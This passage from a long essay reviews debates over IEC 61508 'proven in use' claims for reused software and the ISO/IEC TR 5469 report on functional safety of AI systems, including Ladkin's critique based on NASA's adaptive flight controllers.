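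Ladkin offered the idea as a question. Its obvious weakness is that a fatal move that never occurred in half a million hours could still have a rate as high as 6 × 10⁻⁶ an hour at 95% confidence, six times the SIL 2 limit. The model can help only if the engineer knows enough about the program's structure to rule such moves out. Ladkin and Littlewood cite other researchers who combine the operating record with separate evidence that the program has no faults, which seems a more promising way to make up for too few operating hours. Ladkin (2015) also reported that expert colleagues had successfully applied extensions of the basic formulas in industry, citing a personal communication from J. Braband.

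### Objections from colleagues

Replying to the June 2013 post, Ricque (2013) supported the reasoning but doubted that anyone could use it. He wrote that he did not know a single manufacturer in the process industries with a solid way of collecting data from users. Plant owners keep better records, but their safety functions rarely have to act, since a plant that often needed them would be in permanent trouble. Strict conditions would therefore make "proven in use" useless to plant owners and for programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run much of a plant. It might remain usable for tiny pieces of manufacturers' software.

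In a later message, which Tudor (2013) quoted in the same thread, Ricque described the person who would have to apply the rules as a plant technician with a few days' training in IEC 61508. The technician's boss wants to reuse existing equipment because new models add to the cost of spare parts, and the technician sees no reason why software that has never failed should fail in a "rather similar" use. This example is a good argument for clear rules, but the technician's reasoning is exactly the mistake in the sensor story.

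Martyn Thomas (2013) proposed extra duties in the thread. Independent auditors would certify a company's system for recording failures and check it every year. The company would report each failure, each change to the software and each unforeseen change in its environment to an independent assessor. If the safety case no longer held, the owner would have to make the system safe by other means or withdraw it. This would put the risk of a false claim on the owner. It would also have helped in the sensor story, where two weeks of operation revealed the problem. Ricque answered that the audits would "remain a dream for ever" without a regulator to enforce them.

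Matthew Squair, whose message Tudor also quoted, raised the deepest objection. He argued that hours of operation measure random failures, whereas software fails systematically. A program with a fatal fault that its environment never triggers can run for a thousand years without a problem and still be unsafe elsewhere, so in his view one hour of operation proves as much as a thousand. Ladkin replied that the statistical argument was well rehearsed and that assessors had applied it to emergency systems in English nuclear power stations.

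Squair was right about moving software to a new environment, which is why the inputs have to match. But the conclusion about hours does not follow, because in an unchanged environment, a fault that some rare input triggers about once every 100 hours will probably not appear in a one-hour trial but almost certainly will in a thousand-hour one.

Les Chambers raised a related doubt in 2016. He had once supported a safety case with the record of about 200 control computers that had run for a year without failure, but privately thought the calculation was nonsense. He also denied that two environments for software could ever be identical. In *Modelling and coding guidelines*, Ladkin (2016) answered that engineers must know what inputs their software receives, because otherwise they cannot analyse its hazards either. He then asked whether the logs had captured every input and whether anyone could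 rule out masked failures. Even with perfect logs, Chambers's roughly two million hours of operation would have been enough for SIL 1 but not SIL 2.

Daniels and Tudor renewed the criticism in 2022 with a program that fails on 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without failure and then crashes on leap day in 2020. Ladkin (2022) replied that the date is an input, so the future inputs all differ from the past ones and the record gives no evidence about them. The record is also too short to reach SIL 1. By the formula, 35,040 hours without failure give 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about one in 11,700 hours.

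Daniels and Tudor make a better argument about duration, that running a million copies for an hour each gives no assurance that one copy will run for two hours. Ladkin saw no relevant difference between a million trials of one copy and one trial each of a million copies. He is right if the software resets after each trial, but a program that slowly fills its memory could pass every one-hour run and fail on the second day. Daniels and Tudor accept that the formula may suit a simple interlock that stores nothing, and their list of its limitations largely matches Ladkin and Littlewood's conditions. Their real disagreement is about how much software can meet those conditions.

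In December 2017 Derek Jones, replying to Ladkin about the draft book, objected to its use of the urn model. The model compares running a program to drawing balls from an urn, with one colour for inputs the program handles correctly and another for inputs it gets wrong. Jones said that the model gives every ball equal weight, whereas some faults appear far more often than others. Ladkin answered that the model does not specify how the balls are chosen. Textbook urn examples usually do assume equal chances, so Jones had reason to object, but the formula requires only that the overall chance of drawing a bad ball stay constant.

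The discussion of Ladkin's book also brought up a rule that softens the demand for identical inputs. Ladkin and Littlewood had already cited a 2002 paper by Bishop on rescaling reliability bounds in this way. If pᵢ is how often demand i occurred in testing and pᵢ′ is how often it will occur in the new use, then

new failure probability ≤ max(pᵢ′ / pᵢ) × old failure probability

For example, if no demand becomes more than five times as common, the program can fail at most five times as often. A supplier could still claim SIL 1 with five times the usual record, or 1.5 million hours. But the rule gives no limit if the new use includes a demand that never occurred before, so it would not have helped with the sensor, whose software had never had to handle four errors at once.

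### What the committees adopted

The new rules began at a meeting in Frankfurt on 29 April 2013, where Canning asked the German members of the maintenance team to write better conditions for "proven in use". They finished about three pages of clauses on 4 July. Ladkin told the mailing list that they had tried to include the conditions Littlewood had explained to them over four years, and he invited comments.

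One reply came from Loebl (2013), who had reviewed for the American nuclear regulator a claim that a company's software had run for four or five decades without failure. Loebl sent notes on the literature, including the complaint that IEC 61508 demands very low failure rates without any empirical way to demonstrate them.

The result was IEC TS 61508-3-1, a ten-page technical specification that IEC (2016) published in July. It sets requirements for claiming that pre-existing software is proven in use, but only for SIL 1 and SIL 2. That limit is consistent with the amount of evidence needed, since a continuous SIL 3 function would require 30 million hours of operation without a failure. In March 2016, Ladkin had called the 2010 conditions "incoherent" and written that software without adequate logs would not qualify under the new ones.

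According to IEC, Part 3 of the third edition extends the specification's requirements to systematic capability 3 and 4. Few companies could support claims at those levels with operating hours alone, so the extension presumably also relies on other evidence.

Revising Annex D took longer. Ladkin named it as the next task in July 2013, and by November 2015 the German committee had a working group on it, with guests from other countries. In a 2016 talk, Ladkin set out two options: make minimal corrections and stop, or narrow the annex and have a new IEC committee write a more detailed document. According to IEC (2026), the new Part 7 keeps Annex D but revises it with new wording, explanations and examples.

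## Machine learning and the technical report on AI and functional safety

The methods in Part 3 and the rules for reusing software suit programs that somebody has written out, whereas the developers of a machine-learning (ML) subsystem fit its behaviour to data. According to *Assurance in a connected world*, slides from IET, a British engineering institution, the maintenance team for Part 3 agreed in 2018 to discuss such technology. A year later it decided that it should at least clarify whether the standard bans AI and, if not, prepare guidance. In April 2020, according to IET, SC 65A and SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, agreed to write a report together. KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety* explained that IEC 61508 had no usable information on AI at the time and that its revision was not due to add any.

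The result was ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems*, usually called TR 5469, published on 8 January 2024. As a technical report, it provides information but sets no requirements. Michael Kindermann, who heads functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, worked on it and described its purpose in a message quoted in Chambers's *AI and the virtuous test Oracle* (2023). The AI and safety specialists found that they first needed a common language, because even "risk" meant different things to them. Kindermann said the report gives no clear measure of the integrity a system should reach.

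The report sorts uses of AI by how directly they affect a safety function. The table below follows the text of the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), which adopts the report unchanged.

| Usage level | Where the AI is | May it learn in service? |
|---|---|---|
| A | In the safety-related system | No |
| B | Only in the tools used to develop that system | No |
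| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | No |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | Yes |

The report also sorts the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop Class I technology under existing safety standards, while Class II needs additional methods. For Class III, nobody yet knows methods that would reduce the risk enough, so the report gives no guidance for it at levels A to C. A deep neural network usually belongs to Class II or III, although the code libraries that run it may be Class I.

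### Black boxes and written programs

*Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) separates ML from symbolic AI, programs that reason with explicit rules. Engineers can mostly verify symbolic AI by standard means. They usually have to treat a trained network as a black box, and Ladkin says the techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle software whose inner workings nobody can analyse.

TR 5469 contains a similar diagnosis in more detail. If the safety goal is to detect every pedestrian on the road, somebody has to specify what counts as a pedestrian, including a person in a wheelchair. With ML, the training data largely replace that specification, so engineers have no individual requirements to trace. They also cannot test each safety measure separately, because adding training images to deal with one hazard may change how the network handles another.

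In a June 2023 message that Chambers also quoted, Ladkin wrote that hazard and risk analysis nominally rules out ML subsystems because nobody can calculate their reliability. That seems too strong for a network that has stopped learning. Statistical testing does not require understanding the program, and a network with fixed weights that classifies each image separately meets the condition that nothing carries over between runs. In his 2024 paper, Ladkin accepts that statistical techniques could be used in theory, but calls them controversial for safety-related software.

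TR 5469 describes such an evaluation and cites a paper by Braband, whom Ladkin had also cited, as a comparable analysis. Testers treat the network as a mathematical model with probabilistic behaviour and calculate a confidence limit for its error rate. The test inputs must resemble the inputs in service, which is hard to ensure for a camera on a public road, because a change of season or a replacement sensor can change what the camera records.

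### Networks that keep learning

A network that adjusts its weights in service carries those changes from every run to the next, so a slightly different program accumulated last month's operating hours. These points are inferences from the proven-in-use conditions, which Ladkin's paper does not apply to networks that change.

Retraining between releases has a similar effect, because each retrained network is new software, like version 1.5 of the temperature sensor. If 100 units run continuously and the manufacturer retrains the network every month, each version accumulates about 73,000 operating hours, roughly a quarter of what SIL 1 requires for 95% confidence. Manufacturers often retrain because the inputs have changed, and then the old record is no longer good evidence even for the old version. Recording every failure is difficult with or without retraining, since a network may fail to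 detect a pedestrian without the failure being logged if nobody gets hurt.

### A neural network in the control loop

In April 2021, when the report's drafters were suggesting that it was nearly ready, Ladkin wrote a note criticising it. Ladkin (2022), in *Observations on ML subsystems of safety-related systems*, recalled doubting that many of the drafters understood AI, and ML in particular. When the draft went out for review in June 2022, Ladkin (2022), in *ISO/IEC DTR 5469 out for review*, reminded colleagues of the note, in which he had argued that the drafters "had got the wrong end of the stick". Jones (2022), in *ISO/IEC DTR 5469 out for review*, expected only editorial changes from then on, because anything more would send the document back to the earliest stage.

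The 2024 paper bases the criticism on adaptive control, in which a learning component changes the commands sent to the actuators. In 1989 a DC-10 airliner lost its aerodynamic controls, and the crew steered towards Sioux City by varying the engines' thrust. NASA then tried to automate this on an MD-11, a successor to the DC-10. By Ladkin's account, the pilots moved the controls as usual and a neural network translated their movements into engine commands. Engineers had trained the network beforehand, but it kept adapting during the flight.

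In the early 2000s NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter, the NF-15B, with another adaptive system. The system was meant to let the pilot fly normally after the aircraft lost some control surfaces, for example through battle damage, and to improve certain manoeuvres. Engineers verified such networks by simulating flight across the whole range of possible conditions.

TR 5469, as Ladkin quotes it, describes AI as a model that holds knowledge, combined with an algorithm that infers something from the model and other inputs, "e.g. to make a prediction". Ladkin pictures an algorithm that sends queries to the model. He calls such a model an oracular subsystem, meaning a component that holds knowledge of a domain and answers queries from the rest of the system. This fits some theorem provers well, because a general reasoning program passes certain questions, such as those about arithmetic, to a specialised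 procedure.

In adaptive control, sensor data feed a model of the vehicle and its surroundings. The controller uses that information to command the actuators, the vehicle moves, and the sensors measure the result. Taking the controller to be the report's "algorithm", Ladkin found three mismatches:

- The controller does not query the model, because the designers fix in advance what information it receives.
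- The controller produces commands for the actuators and not a prediction.
- The controller receives no inputs except those from the model.

Ladkin accepted that control could be a special case of the report's layout, with the query and the extra inputs left out, but called the difference in output irreconcilable. This part of the argument is weak because prediction is only an example in the report, as Ladkin noted, and he did not examine any other output. The ISO and IEC vocabulary for AI, on which the report relies, includes decisions among the outputs of an AI system, and a command to an actuator can reasonably count as a decision.

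Ladkin also criticized a passage that compares the algorithm to a software library containing little knowledge of the application's goals. According to this passage, the algorithm itself "does not play a functional safety role", and engineers can often handle it under IEC 61508. Ladkin objected that an adaptive controller embodies all the knowledge of the goals, since it does the controlling, and that it is nothing like a library, since it contains a neural network. He argued that it has a major safety role because its wrong commands can cause harm, and that any safety function has to sit between it and the actuators. He also found it implausible that IEC 61508 covers such a controller, when the committees were writing the report because the standard does not cover AI.

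### The draft and the published text

These objections depend on treating the whole controller as the algorithm. The passage, which Ladkin reprinted in an appendix, lists neural networks among the algorithms and describes models as something machine learning can produce from data. The drafters therefore seem to use "algorithm" for the bare network and "model" for what the network has learned. On that reading, the learned part has the safety role, and the drafters acknowledge that it can be too complex to verify. Ladkin instead uses "model" for an estimate of the state of the vehicle and its surroundings. The drafters invited the confusion by defining neither term, as Ladkin pointed out.

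The appendix also shows that the wording comes from the June 2022 draft. The published report differs, although Jones had expected only editorial changes. It describes AI as a model combined with parameters produced by training. It omits the sentence denying the algorithm a safety role and states that achieving functional safety includes demonstrating that the model functions correctly. In these terms, the NF-15B's network is the model, its weights are the parameters and its commands are the output, which removes most of the conflict. The comparison with software libraries remains, but only for a model without its parameters. Ladkin's paper appeared seven months after the published report and still attributed the old wording to it.

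Another part of the report fits control better. Its "three-stage realization principle" divides the work of an AI system into acquiring data, inducing knowledge from data and human expertise, and processing to generate outputs. A note gives a more detailed version, "Sense-Understand-Decide-Act", which is close to a control loop. But according to another note, the diagram leaves out the feedback loops of systems that change the real world. Feedback is the central feature of control, so Ladkin had a point about the general picture.

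A later clause puts a conventional safety function after an AI controller, where Ladkin wanted it, to keep the controller's commands within limits. The clause also addresses the delay in a moving vehicle's response, which matters in flight. Because of this delay, a command that looks harmless may still carry the vehicle into danger, so the report recommends methods from control theory that calculate a region the vehicle will not leave, even under some limited worst-case command.

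Learning in flight is a bigger problem for the report. Its table allows learning in service only at level D, where the AI cannot affect a safety function. The NASA networks adapted in flight while helping to steer the aircraft, so they could hardly have qualified for level D. Ladkin was right that the report does not properly cover such systems, but the restriction on learning in service is a better reason than the ones he gave.

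### Judging a model by its answers

In the same paper Ladkin proposed some properties for assessing models. He defined a domain as a collection of types of object with their properties, relations and operations, and a model as a computational means of answering questions about a domain. The properties are:

- **Precise or vague:** a model is precise in so far as questions in its domain have definite real-world answers, and otherwise vague.
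- **Accurate:** its answers agree with the real-world answers.
- **Traceable:** it can produce, on request, a chain of reasoning that justifies an answer.
- **Commutatively invariant:** it makes the same decisions whatever the order in which it received its training data.

Ladkin's example is a network that decides whether a magnetic resonance scan is normal. The model is vague because there is no exact boundary between normal and anomalous, but it can still be accurate. It has to translate the pixels correctly into parts of the body and pick out the areas that deserve concern. Doctors judge its accuracy by comparing its results with expert opinion and patients' outcomes. If the network can also list the anatomy it identified and the features that made an area suspicious, it is traceable, and a doctor can check those steps.

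The definition of accuracy is awkward here, because a vague question has no definite answer for the network to match. If two radiologists disagree about a shadow, somebody has to decide whose opinion counts before anyone can calculate an error rate. Ladkin's appeal to experts and outcomes is sensible, but it does not settle which radiologist's opinion to use.

The interest in training order came from a Cambridge group around Ross Anderson, which obtained networks that behaved differently by reordering the same training data. Researchers from Google and elsewhere had also found that several different networks often fit the same training data, which leaves a network's behaviour underspecified. In June 2022 Ladkin reported that senior people in AI thought it quite possible that deep learning "does not work". That was a poor forecast for deep learning in general, but the finding that the same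 data can produce different networks still matters to an assessor, because evidence about one network may not apply to another.

For an adaptive controller, Ladkin requires accuracy on every input within its operating range. For a model that answers queries, engineers have to find out which queries the system will ask and argue that the model is accurate on those. He calls the translation of these properties into risk "the big question" and leaves it open, which is a large omission. A scan reader that is accurate in 99% of cases might be useful to a doctor, but that accuracy is far too low for a safety function that may fail only once in 10,000 calls. An assessor can learn from the properties what to look for, but they do not include the number that Ladkin demands of other software.

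### Whether AI needs new standards

In August 2021 the IET's transport policy panel recommended a new standard for the functional safety of programmable systems. Phil (2021), in *New IET report*, quoted Ladkin's first reaction. Ladkin could endorse the idea in theory, since there was much in IEC 61508 "not to like", but he saw almost no chance that volunteers would produce an alternative. The two existing maintenance teams had about 90 members each, and he expected their revision to take eight or nine years. Jones (2021), in *New IET report*, then quoted the panel's reason, that autonomy is a "complete paradigm shift" and verification had not caught up with it.

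Ladkin (2021), in *New IET report*, summarised this as "AI changes everything" and called it a very unimpressive argument. NASA had used its existing standards to verify the networks it flew a quarter of a century earlier, and the panel had not mentioned that work. People Ladkin knew in the field thought that engineers could build criteria for AI onto existing safety standards, though he added that they might or might not be right.

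By 2024 Ladkin was arguing that electrotechnical standards do not adequately address adaptive controllers. The two positions are compatible, because a standard can need additions without needing to be replaced, and NASA was not working to IEC 61508. But the NASA precedent is weaker evidence than Ladkin suggested in 2021, because research flights over an almost empty desert do not need the kind of failure rate that a SIL sets for equipment in daily use.

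In August 2024 Ladkin also complained to the mailing list about the people writing the rules. He said that perhaps one or two of those he knew in the field had worked with any AI technology before the standards effort began, and compared this to explaining how to build compilers without understanding how to parse a language. He was describing only people he knew, and according to Kindermann, AI specialists were taking part. But Kindermann also wrote that, at least in Germany, the largest group came from test houses, which test and certify products. Ladkin still expected technical standards, perhaps backed by laws, to be what constrains AI in safety-related systems.

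Kindermann (2025), in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, argued for writing rules now. Some AI systems might save lives, so engineers need to know when they may use them. Today an engineer would have to explain after an accident why the system used AI, and one day might have to explain why it did not. Kindermann also saw developers put data into a system and cheer when it behaved well. He wanted them to manage requirements, control versions and prove that the concept works.

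Les Chambers called such efforts "fruitless" for self-driving cars, in a reply quoted by Hunter (2025) in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*. Chambers argued that nobody fully understands why the networks work and that the best way to reach SIL 4 is to remove them, though he expected trustworthy networks eventually. His argument is strongest for cars, where the inputs are endlessly varied, and much weaker for a small sensor with a few measured inputs, which is closer to Kindermann's business. A standard could also require removing the network, and TR 5469 already comes close to that for Class III.

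*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) refers to the usage levels in TR 5469 and describes an extension of the report's architectures. The extension adds a guard on the inputs and a compulsory monitor for the AI's inputs, internal processes and outputs. In TR 5469, monitoring is one option among several.

The committees are meanwhile turning the report into a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. According to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, they registered Part 1, which covers requirements, on 6 May 2024. Part 2 gives guidance, and Part 3 gives examples. ISO/IEC recorded that the comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026. In June, ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026) still listed the specification as a draft.

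According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, the guidance covers conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, so an adaptive controller protected this way should fall within its scope. DIRA's *ISO/IEC TS 22440*, a notice for a webinar on the specification, also mentions AI that decides how a robot behaves, which goes beyond prediction. These descriptions answer Ladkin's objection about outputs, but they do not show whether the drafts describe feedback properly or allow a controller to learn in service. The 2024 paper appears to be Ladkin's latest published comment on the subject. In February 2026 SCSC's *SSS26 Programme* listed him for a session called "Possibility Analysis".
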